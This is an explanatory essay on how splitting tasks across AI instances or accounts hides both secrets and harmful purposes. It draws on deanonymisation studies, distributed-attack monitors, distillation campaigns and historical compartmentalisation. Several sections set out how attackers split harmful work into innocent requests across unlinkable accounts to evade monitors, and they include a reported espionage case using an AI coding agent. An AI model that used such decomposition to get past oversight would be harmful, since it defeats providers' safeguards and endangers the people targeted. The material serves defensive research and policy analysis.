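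In a harder test, success depended heavily on the number of fragments available. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films and divided each person's comments into two profiles, one from the main film forum and one from smaller forums. Using film opinions to link the profiles, the system matched 8.5% of users at 90% precision. The rate rose from 3.1% for users whose profiles had only one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more.

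### When the right person may not be there

These tests were easier than real life in some ways. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn probably take less care to stay anonymous than people who don't. Every target in the main tests also had a true match among the candidates, so those tests didn't measure how the system performs when there is no match.

Lermen and colleagues worked out how precision changes when some targets have no match. Let π be the share of targets who do have one. Of these, the system names a share R correctly and a share W wrongly. Of the targets without a match, it names somebody anyway in a share F. Then

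precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F).

Suppose R is 50%, W is 2% and F is 1%. If every target has a match, precision is 96%. If only one target in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 33%, because false claims about the other 99 outnumber the correct ones.

The researchers report that their system could find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, provided it claimed only its most certain matches. I wouldn't put much weight on this. By the formula, this result requires F to be about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 targets without a match, so the estimate must rest on seeing no false claims among them. If F were actually one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%, yet a test of that size would still produce no false claims more than a third of the time.

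Identifications from real anonymous writing can also be hard to check, because there may be no record of who the writers were. The AI company Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 who had discussed past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of these identifications correct but couldn't fully verify any of them. Ko and colleagues had the same difficulty with search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and could corroborate ten identities from public evidence.

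Wen and Li (2026) avoided this problem in *AgentDoxx* by writing 822 artificial interviews based on real people's public web pages, so they knew every subject's identity. The best systems identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. When the six strongest systems expressed high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an aggregator could discard most wrong guesses without checking each one.

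In the full set of 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, though, Wen and Li found only 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4%. They used a different procedure, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Also, everyone in the artificial set had a public page containing the details used to write the interview, and many of the real interviewees may not have one. The hard part was finding the right page, since the systems identified the person 91% of the time once the subject's name appeared in the search results.

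Some of the auxiliary information was already in the models' weights. With web search switched off, three of the models still named between 15% and 28% of the subjects. Removing names and other standard identifiers from the text also gave limited protection, because a job, a project and a date can identify someone. Of 143 sampled interviews that at least one system had solved, 85.3% were still solved by at least one system after the removal.

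### The falling cost of assembly

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but they think the work could take a person hours, and their agent did it in minutes. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar costs for a related task. Given a person's name and employer or university, its system assembled a profile from public sources in under ten minutes for less than $3, and more than 90% of the facts in the profile were accurate.

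These prices come from single studies, and the comparison with human work is an estimate, so they don't show how fast the cost is falling. But they undermine the common assumption that scattered facts are safe because nobody will bother to collect them. The power company may have relied on this assumption without noticing. Planning notices, job advertisements and old news stories might reveal what equipment each substation has, but until recently someone had to read them all. At a few dollars per site, a saboteur could check every substation in the region.

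An aggregator may get the sensitive fact without asking for it. Ko and colleagues gave agents paired sets of invented records and a harmless analytical task, and Claude 4.5 identified the person anyway in 16 of 20 cases. Similarly, if the power company asks an instance to tidy three sets of notes, the instance might reveal without being asked that they all concern Mill Lane.

### The Nth Country Experiment

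In the spring of 1964, the American government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether public information was enough to design a nuclear weapon. Officials were worried about how many more countries might get the bomb. The laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to produce a credible design without any classified information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025) has released heavily censored versions of the reports.

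To avoid leaking information, the laboratory let the physicists communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow might have shown them that they were on the right track. They had unclassified technical support and the use of the laboratory's computers. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final design.

The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Nobody built or tested the device. Dobson and Selden did not learn whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

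The physicists' design is an unusually clear case of a sensitive whole made from harmless parts. Their sources were all public, but the law made the design secret as soon as they created it. When the Department of Energy released the summary report, its reviewers removed the list of public works the physicists had read. The list would have saved another aggregator much of the searching.

But a design alone is not enough to build a weapon. The National Security Archive describes access to fissile material, the nuclear fuel for a bomb, as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The experiment's own report estimated that a plant to make it would cost about $60 million at the time and need several hundred staff. Building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working alongside others and can't easily write down. Frank doubted that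 even stolen blueprints would transfer that understanding. He also doubted that just any three physicists could have matched the result, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

### What the aggregators knew and what they could check

| Case | What the aggregator had at the start | How anyone could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and the table-holders | A correct plan and a description of each agent's table | Researchers compared her answer with the known fact |
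| Deanonymisation | In the main matching tests, a pool that always contained the right person | Links that users had published, or human judgement for the real interviews |
| Nth Country Experiment | Advanced training, two decades of published science and the knowledge that a bomb was possible | Weapons experts assessed the design, without a test |

In all three cases, the aggregator knew that there was something to find. The physicists considered this an advantage over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who hadn't been sure that a bomb could be built. Alice knew from her plan both that the fact existed and which tables led to it. A saboteur interested in the power company starts out knowing less than Alice, but still knows that some transformer must be the worst one to lose. Splitting probably protects better against someone who only wonders whether the company is hiding a problem, because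 that person doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

An answer's usefulness also depends on whether it can be checked. Once an agent proposes a name, someone can often compare it with a public profile in minutes, so a method that is wrong half the time may still be useful. The physicists had no cheap way to confirm their design, and a government in their position would have been risking a costly programme on it. The saboteur can't verify a reconstructed ranking without the company's tables, but may not need to, because attacking Mill Lane would still cause a blackout even if it is only the fifth-worst transformer to lose.

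## Can a provider tell that separate accounts feed one aggregator?

A provider can sometimes link separate accounts by their shared payment details, timing or unusual wording, but it can't see where the answers go afterwards. Suppose a saboteur asks the power company's assistants about the location of the Mill Lane transformer from one account, its condition from another and its repair time from a third. Three employees who never share the answers with each other could have sent the same requests.

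Most safeguards judge a single request or conversation. Making those judgments more accurate doesn't solve the problem, because no single request or conversation contains the harm. The limit on leakage per answer that Glukhov and colleagues analysed has the same weakness when the secret is revealed only by combining answers.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world and divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic recognised the campaign later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. In the paper's own test, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack that stayed within a single conversation, but only about 20%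 of those spread over several.

### Grouping requests by meaning

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that compares conversations from different accounts as requests arrive. A language model first scores each request, together with the conversation so far, for suspiciousness from 0 to 1. An embedding model then converts the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor compares the new list with the average of each existing cluster of conversations and adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.

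Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations. When their highest scores add up to more than a threshold, or when the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, another language model reads the request alongside related ones from other accounts and decides whether to refuse it. Suppose an ordinary monitor refuses anything above 0.8, and a cluster's three highest scores must total more than 1.2 to trigger a review. Three conversations that score 0.45 each would pass the ordinary monitor, but their total of 1.35 would trigger a review.

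Comparing a request with a few cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The final review is slow, but few requests needed it, so about 99% of traffic had almost no added delay.

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid split cybersecurity exercises among recorded coding and web-chat conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. They compared GPT-4.1 mini with and without the clusters.

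| Harmless conversations per harmful one | What the monitor reads | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Related conversations across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Related conversations across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation | 85% | 9.01% |
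| 100 | Related conversations across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The single-conversation monitor did better here than in the 20% test, which used a smaller set of hard tasks, so its performance seems to vary a good deal with the attack. Reading across accounts still helped at both levels of traffic. When both monitors caught 85% of attacks at the higher level, the cross-account monitor refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the single-conversation monitor.

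Those refusals are still a serious problem. They are false blocks, meaning legitimate requests refused because the monitor wrongly flagged them as part of a harmful whole. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false-block rate of 1.47% means about 400 false blocks, more than the number of harmful conversations. A real service probably has a far smaller proportion of harmful traffic. With 10 million harmless conversations a day, the same rate would produce 147,000 false blocks.

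The monitor also needs time to collect evidence. In one comparison at the higher level of traffic, its detection delay was 25.4 harmful turns, compared with 37.2 for the single-conversation monitor. That improvement is useful against a long cyberattack, but a saboteur who needs three answers would finish long before detection.

Six testers made more than 100,000 attempts to get past successive versions of the monitor over two months. They found weaknesses that led to a redesign, but Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence from the monitor. The monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) because the testers reused similar material across accounts.

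### Who asks and who collects

Clustering shows that requests concern the same subject, but it doesn't show that one person receives the answers. Two engineers repairing the same transformer will ask very similar questions. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect through accounts, timing, routing and similar records. An access coalition is an aggregator, the party that puts the answers together.

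Access coalitions and linkable groups often don't match. A saboteur with three unconnected accounts is one access coalition spread over three linkable groups. An office that shares an account is one linkable group, but its employees may never exchange answers.

Sun and colleagues prove that a provider can't tell from requests alone whether separate accounts feed one aggregator. They describe two worlds in which the provider receives exactly the same requests from the same accounts at the same times. In one, three answers go to a saboteur, and in the other, they go to three employees who keep them to themselves. Any rule the provider follows will treat both worlds alike, so the provider will either refuse an employee or serve the saboteur. Using a better model to read the requests doesn't help, and neither does checking the answers, because they are generated from the same requests. The provider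 needs linkage, which is evidence from outside the text that separate accounts or requests belong to the same party.

A provider that is good at linking accounts may still miss an aggregator, because the aggregator doesn't have to own any of them. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying up other people's conversations as harder to stop than direct attempts to copy a model.

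### The price of stopping one attack

How much protection can a provider buy by refusing some legitimate requests? Sun and colleagues calculated the best possible result for an ideal defender that sees the complete history, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each request would provide. They assumed that the attacker gets one attempt at each part of the task, and that nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from legitimate requests for the same part. The lowest success rate the defender can force on the attacker is then

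success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the average number of legitimate requests that the defender refuses during an attack. For a single task, D is the number of legitimate requests for the part that legitimate users request least. For several tasks, D is the sum of this number over all the tasks.

Suppose the saboteur needs the location, condition and repair time of the Mill Lane transformer. Over the same period, employees ask for the location 40 times, the condition 25 times and the repair time 12 times. Because the saboteur needs all three, withholding any one is enough. Withholding the repair time denies the fewest employee requests, so D is 12.

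The provider receives 13 requests for the repair time, 12 from employees and one from the saboteur. It flips a coin once. If the coin lands heads, it refuses all 13, and if it lands tails, it answers them all. On average it refuses 6 legitimate requests, and the saboteur succeeds with probability

1 − 6/12 = 0.5.

To stop the saboteur every time, the provider would have to refuse all 12 employees.

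No rule can do better than the coin flip, because each of the 13 requests is equally likely to be the saboteur's. A rule that stops the saboteur's request with probability p also refuses 12p legitimate ones on average. Withholding the condition or the location with the same probability would mean refusing 25p or 40p legitimate requests. The number of legitimate requests refused also grows with demand. If employees had asked for the repair time 1,200 times, refusing 6 of their requests would have lowered the saboteur's chance of success by only half a percentage point.

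### How legitimate users are grouped

Sun and colleagues applied this to 91 cybersecurity programming tasks that models refuse when asked outright. The tasks have 365 parts, each of which looks acceptable by itself, and the dataset contains 11,393 legitimate requests for these parts. Adding up the requests for the least-requested part of each task gives a D of 1,998. Stopping every attack would therefore mean refusing 1,998 of the legitimate requests, or 17.54%. If the provider may refuse only 1%, about 114 requests, attackers would still succeed around 94% of the time under the formula.

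The 17.54% figure applies when every legitimate job comes from a group the service has never seen before, just as the attacker's requests do. If legitimate requests for each part instead keep coming from the same recognisable group, the provider can choose one part of each task and refuse the first request for it from any unfamiliar group. This stops every attack and wrongly blocks one legitimate request per task, or 91 in total, which is 0.80% of the legitimate requests. The requests are the same in both cases, and only the accounts they come from differ.

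Real traffic would probably fall between these extremes. Sun and colleagues also generated 800 random groupings and let the defender refuse newcomers until it reached the 1% cap. The median attack success rate was about 80%, with a range of 36% to 91% in the middle 90% of cases. A power company whose engineers keep the same work accounts for years might be near the end that favours the defender, while a free chatbot with many new visitors would be closer to the other end. However, Sun and colleagues found that the defender loses the favourable case when the attacker can make repeated attempts.

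### Ten policies under a 1% cap

They then tested ten policies, each allowed to refuse at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. One was no defence, eight were methods a provider could run, and one used perfect knowledge of what every request would provide. None reliably stopped attacks within both limits. The table shows some results for 21 tasks set aside for the final test, with one attempt per part.

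| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests for the same parts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| A running summary of related requests | 97.64% | 0.64% |
| Matching requests to a list of known parts | 93.88% | 1.42% |
| Perfect knowledge, with one record for all users | 0% | 22.34% |
| Perfect knowledge, with a separate record for each linkable group | 100% | 0% |

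The last two rows show why better recognition isn't enough. A provider that keeps one record for all users treats strangers who each ask for one part as if they were completing the task together, so it refuses many of them. If it keeps separate records, an attacker whose accounts can't be linked never appears to have more than one part.

The second row, which seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that clusters did catch attacks, tests an adaptation of their method. Its small judge model read only short extracts of the requests, while the original read much more of each agent's work and had a higher false-block rate than this test allowed. The background traffic may explain more of the difference. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web conversations, whereas this test included many legitimate users who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. Clustering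 probably helps when an attack stands out from the surrounding traffic, and helps less as more people have legitimate reasons to ask the same questions.

The study is a preprint, and its tasks are synthetic. AI models generated the legitimate versions of each request, and the researchers kept only those whose answers passed the same tests as the attacker's. No public dataset shows who pools answers outside a service or which accounts belong together, so the researchers constructed both. Their results show what happens if many legitimate users want the same parts, but not how often they do. The formula also assumes that the attacker's account gives nothing away, but real aggregators can be careless.

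### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

The largest public cases of pooling answers involve distillation, training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the large providers prohibit competitors from doing so without permission. A single answer is of little use for copying a model, which takes an enormous number of them.

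On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any customer might send that prompt once, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

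Anthropic linked the accounts using IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic says the evidence was strong enough to trace some accounts to particular researchers.

Linking accounts didn't always separate the copiers from other customers. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A provider that bans the whole network also cuts off those customers, some of whom may not have known how the reseller got its access.

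These are a company's accusations against competitors, and the statement doesn't include the underlying logs. Other reports describe a similar pattern. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a US government advisory of 8 September 2026 named six Chinese companies. The companies spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

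On 30 September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped a campaign first seen in early July. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users but attributed only a core cluster to people linked to Moonshot, which has previously denied building its models this way. Finding accounts that behave alike is evidently easier than establishing who receives their answers.

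Copying also leaves far more evidence than a small split task. The accounts in Anthropic's February case averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, and many of the prompts were repetitive. The saboteur needs to ask only three questions, all different. Late detection is also more useful against copying. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting, and that early evidence suggests its newer safeguards have reduced the data collected by 90% to 99%. A ban after two hours denies a copier most of the planned dataset, but a saboteur would already have the ranking.

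Legitimate users can look suspicious too. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that efforts to prevent copying should not discourage authorised distillation or other legitimate uses, and calls this balance particularly challenging. A researcher who sends a model thousands of similar test questions might be hard to distinguish by volume alone from someone trying to copy the model.

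### Identity checks and trusted access

Sun and colleagues list several remedies that their limit doesn't rule out, because each remedy either adds evidence about who is asking or restricts what people can combine. Verified identity is the most direct. If each person could have only one account, the provider could link the saboteur's three requests and judge them as one history. Sharing histories helped the table-holders in Patil and colleagues' experiment in much the same way.

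The provider would then hold people's legal names next to their conversations, which may include medical or legal questions. Some people have no suitable documents, and others have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who wants advice on reporting an employer. Anthropic has taken the narrower approach of tightening checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudulent users exploited most. This spares most customers but burdens students and small companies. Privacy-preserving credentials might let people prove that they have only one account without giving the provider their names. Somebody would still have to issue the credentials and decide who qualifies, and none of these measures would stop three friends with one account each from pooling their answers.

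Trusted-access programmes verify what people need as well as who they are. In testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, the Forum's director gave two examples, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which both offer advanced cybersecurity capabilities to trusted defenders (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

Under the formula, such programmes could work by lowering D. If 9 of the 12 employees who ask for repair times join a programme that checks their jobs, only 3 legitimate requests still come through the open service, and D falls from 12 to 3. Withholding repair times there would then block a quarter as many legitimate requests as before. But those 3 people might be contractors or new staff who need the information just as much. A public programme could easily leave out independent researchers and small foreign firms. An approved member could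 also be dishonest or pass answers to someone else.

### Payment, rate limits and restricted answers

Charging for accounts makes it expensive to keep opening new ones, and shared payment details can link accounts to each other. But charging also excludes people who have no bank card or can't afford a subscription. Payment is also weak evidence of who uses an account. According to ITPro, the government advisory describes companies that bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

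Rate limits slow down an aggregator who needs many answers, but they don't affect someone with only three questions. Even if a provider had limited every account to 100 exchanges a day, the 24,000 accounts in the Anthropic case could have collected 2.4 million a day and reached 16 million in a week. A stricter limit would hinder copying more, but it would also hinder honest developers whose programs send thousands of requests.

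A provider can also restrict what the answers contain without knowing who collects them. OpenAI hides its models' detailed reasoning because it is valuable for training a copy. In internal tests described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, attempts to recover this reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Hiding the reasoning works because most customers don't need it. The same approach would not suit the repair time, because the engineer at Mill Lane needs it.

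### Sharing between providers

If an aggregator spreads requests over several providers, each sees only part of the evidence. Copiers may switch providers in response to defences. IBTimes UK reports claims from anonymous sources that Chinese companies turned to OpenAI after Anthropic made its models harder to copy, but stresses that no public technical evidence confirms this.

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats such as suspected attackers and their methods, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Progress Update* says members have shared all three kinds of information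 and plan a trial with companies outside the group. Anthropic also shares technical indicators of copying with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

Sharing indicators helps when one provider has already identified an attacker, because a second provider can then, for example, search its own records for the same network of addresses. It helps much less when the saboteur has asked each of three companies one innocent question, since none of them has anything to report. To link the questions, the companies would have to compare users' conversations, and the Forum's published categories don't include a shared record of conversations.

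Such a record would itself be dangerous because it would combine what people had deliberately told different services. Lermen and colleagues' experiments suggest that a language model could identify some of these people from the details. Whoever ran the record would also have far more material to aggregate than the saboteur. Sharing only account identifiers or payment fingerprints would reveal less, but someone whom one company wrongly flagged might lose access to all the companies' services.

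Legal uncertainty also discourages sharing. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in a policy brief that American AI companies could face antitrust prosecution if they shared large amounts of user data or other information they use to set prices. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may tell each other, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to the government.

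## What does splitting cost, and what does it hide?

A company that splits its own work usually knows who its users are, so it avoids much of the difficulty a provider has in linking accounts. Splitting does little harm to the results when the parts are independent, like the three columns of the ranking, but it can halve the success rate when each step depends on the one before. It also hides the purpose of the work from the instances that do it, including any that would have refused if they had known it.

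### Which tasks gain and which lose

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent group on six sets of tasks. They ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set with the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget, so no group could do better just by using more computing. The table shows the share of tasks that a single agent and two of the groups completed. In one group, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the other, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.

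| Tasks | Single agent | Separate agents | Agents under an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office work | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis gained the most because it divides naturally. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. On planning tasks, all four kinds of group had success rates 39% to 70% lower than the single agent's. To build a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrated group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the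 crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing.

The separate agents exchange nothing, so they are the closest to a split made for secrecy. They did worse than a single agent on four of the six sets. But they all had the same tools, so none of them lacked information. The figures therefore measure the performance lost by dividing the work, and withholding data would probably add to that loss. A better final step might recover some of the loss.

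The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are much weaker than those of late 2026. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, which suggests that splitting will look less attractive as models improve. That threshold is uncertain because the statistical evidence for it weakened when they accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

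Some ways of dividing work do help strong models. In *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (2025), a small model learned when to consult OpenAI's much stronger o3 and how to phrase the questions. When the small model was encouraged to consult o3 freely, the pair beat o3 alone on three of four datasets. But the small model had the whole problem in its context, so this arrangement would not hide sensitive information from it.

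### Why dependent steps suffer

Part of the loss comes from the fixed token budget. The systems in Kim and colleagues' study used an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns, with roughly 670 tokens for each, while the orchestrated group took about 28 turns, with roughly 170 for each, and used some of those on messages between agents. A company can partly solve this by paying for more tokens, but the cost rises with the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in application development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total use kept rising as more were added.

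Paying for more tokens can't replace information that an instance never receives. Suppose one instance reads a document X and sends a message M to a second instance, which has no other access to the document and writes an answer Y. Then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M),

where I is mutual information, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's measure of leakage. However capable the second instance is, its answer can't reflect more of the document than the message contained. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this inequality to argue that groups lose information at every handover. In its tests on three model families with equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require several connected facts.

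A message can include everything important despite the inequality. A repair time, for example, fits in one number. But the sender may omit something important when it can't tell which details the recipient will need. Suppose the power company's route planner plans to switch off a line so that a crew can work on it, and the current will then flow through the transformer at Mill Lane. The defects instance has the information that this transformer is failing, but has no reason to send it to the route planner, which has no reason to request it. The split could then cause the blackout that the company was trying to prevent.

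### The card machines at Los Alamos

Compartmentalisation has caused similar problems for people. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls how staff at the wartime laboratory calculated what would happen inside an atomic bomb. Before their punched-card machines arrived, they tested the method with a room of women using desk calculators. One woman only multiplied, another only added and a third only cubed numbers. Dividing the arithmetic this way was much faster than having each person do every step.

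Withholding the purpose of the work at Los Alamos slowed it down. The Army sent young soldiers with engineering ability to run the calculating machines, but nobody told them what the numbers meant. According to Feynman, the group completed three problems in nine months. After he got permission to explain the project to them, they completed nine in three months.

Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, gives similar figures but a more complicated explanation. The group had been completing less than one problem a month, then completed 12 between April and July 1945. Much of the improvement came from running up to three problems at once, with cards of different colours, on machines that would otherwise have stood idle. The laboratory had also started using better multiplying machines in November 1944, and in January 1945 Feynman replaced a supervisor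 who had been neglecting the work.

The new machines and the new supervisor can't explain the whole jump, because the group still finished nothing in March. Archer thinks the staff were probably told what the work was for in April. That may even have led them to run several problems at once, since they began inventing better methods once they understood the work. But this was one group with no comparison group, and much of the story rests on Feynman's memory. The case is reasonable evidence that secrecy slowed the work, but it can't reliably show by how much.

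Some of the improvement also came from the soldiers' excitement at learning that they were helping to fight a war, which probably doesn't carry over to AI instances. The benefit of understanding the calculation is more transferable. The staff noticed that an error on one card initially affected only its neighbours, so they could rerun about ten cards around it while the full pack of fifty kept going. Similarly, an instance told that it is reading repair times can question an entry of 20,000 days, while one given only unlabelled numbers will probably multiply it without flagging a problem.

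### The warnings before September 2001

The 9/11 Commission found that American agencies had failed to combine what they knew. In January 2000, for example, the National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the future hijackers. It hadn't distributed the information, and nobody had asked for it. In other cases, agencies distributed information through a restricted channel, or someone asked for it but the rules prevented sharing.

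The commission blamed a system that required people to demonstrate a "need to know" before they received information. Such a system depends on someone knowing in advance who will need the information. The route planner's case has the same flaw, because nobody expected the planner to need defect reports.

The commission's findings are stronger evidence than Feynman's story because they come from a large official investigation with many interviews, but they still have limits. Hindsight makes it easy to pick out the warnings that mattered from the many that didn't, and nobody can rerun the events with better sharing. The findings also don't measure how many secrets the same rules protected. Even the cause of the failure to share warnings is disputed. In 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft attributed it to Justice Department memoranda from 1995, but the Federation of American Scientists reports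 that a study by the commission's own staff called this an oversimplification.

The commission recommended writing each report in its most shareable form, without the sources and methods behind it, and letting users in any agency search for it. They could then ask for more details. The network would grant or refuse these requests by rule and record who had seen what. The power company could do something similar by letting the route planner see that a restricted record exists for Mill Lane. But that notice alone would suggest that something is wrong with the transformer.

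### An instance can't refuse a purpose it can't see

The main objection to splitting concerns safety more than efficiency. A model can refuse a harmful request only if something in its input suggests harm, and a good split removes that evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents a case in which, as Brown and colleagues recount, the attackers divided their operation into tasks that looked innocent.

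The inequality about messages shows why the conflict is hard to avoid. Let H be the purpose of the work, W the whole task and F the fragment that one instance receives. If the purpose affects the fragment only by determining the task, then

I(H; F) ≤ I(W; F).

A fragment can't reveal more about a task's purpose than it reveals about the whole task. If it reveals nothing about the task, as with a single Shamir share, the instance holding it has no basis for refusing. But a defect report reveals a lot about Mill Lane and hardly anything about why someone wants the report summarized, so a poor split can leak the secret and still hide the misuse. Evidence from outside the task, such as a verified job title, can help because this limit doesn't apply to it.

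People who work on fragments lose the same ability to object. When a colleague told Feynman about the bomb project, Feynman first said he didn't want to join, but he changed his mind after a few minutes of thinking about what Germany might do with such a weapon. He could make that decision only because his colleague had broken the rules and told him the secret. The soldiers at the card machines couldn't make a comparable decision until somebody explained the work to them.

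The objection is more serious when a person divides the task and submits only the parts, because no model receives the whole. If a planner instead gives the whole task to an orchestrator model, at least one instance sees the purpose and can refuse.

### Checking before the division and after the assembly

Defenders of splitting can reply that the instances needn't judge the task's purpose, because someone else can check the purpose before the task is divided and the result after the parts are combined. Both checks are useful, but each requires a checker who sees more than the instances do.

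To approve the ranking in the first check, the checker needs to know who wants it, which tables it will use and who will receive it, but doesn't need to see the tables themselves. The checker learns from the plan that the company is looking for its most damaging potential failure, but not where that failure is. The check is weak against lying, because a dishonest planner would submit the same request and explanation as an honest one.

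A check after assembly can catch problems that nobody foresaw, such as a maintenance summary that happens to identify the worst transformer. Kim and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that reviewing combined work helps. Agents overlooked information established earlier in the task in 24.1% of cases when they worked separately, and in 8.3% when an orchestrator brought their work together. Those mistakes were accidental, though, and misuse may be harder to spot. The study also estimates that errors multiplied 17.2 times among separate agents and 4.4 times under an orchestrator, but these figures measure extra work in the agents' records. The groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

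The second check has to read the finished result, so the checker learns the secret. It also comes too late if the instances have already acted, such as by sending messages or changing settings. And it works only if the parts are combined somewhere the checker can see, so a saboteur can bypass it by copying the separate answers into a notebook.

Feynman's account of Oak Ridge, the plant that separated uranium for the bomb, shows how much a good checker may need to know. The Army kept most of the plant's staff ignorant of what they were making. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited, he saw that the way they planned to handle purified uranium in solution could set off a deadly nuclear reaction. Feynman then inspected the whole plant and found a danger Segrè had missed. Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room but not the boxes directly behind the same wall in the next room, and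 the contents of the two rooms had to be judged together.

The Army had concluded that the plant would never hold enough material for an explosion. It didn't know that water makes neutrons far more effective, so a much smaller amount was dangerous. A checker therefore needs expertise as well as access. Feynman also refused to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics, because he thought they couldn't follow rules they didn't understand. The colonel in charge thought for five minutes and let him explain.

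### Who could be the checker?

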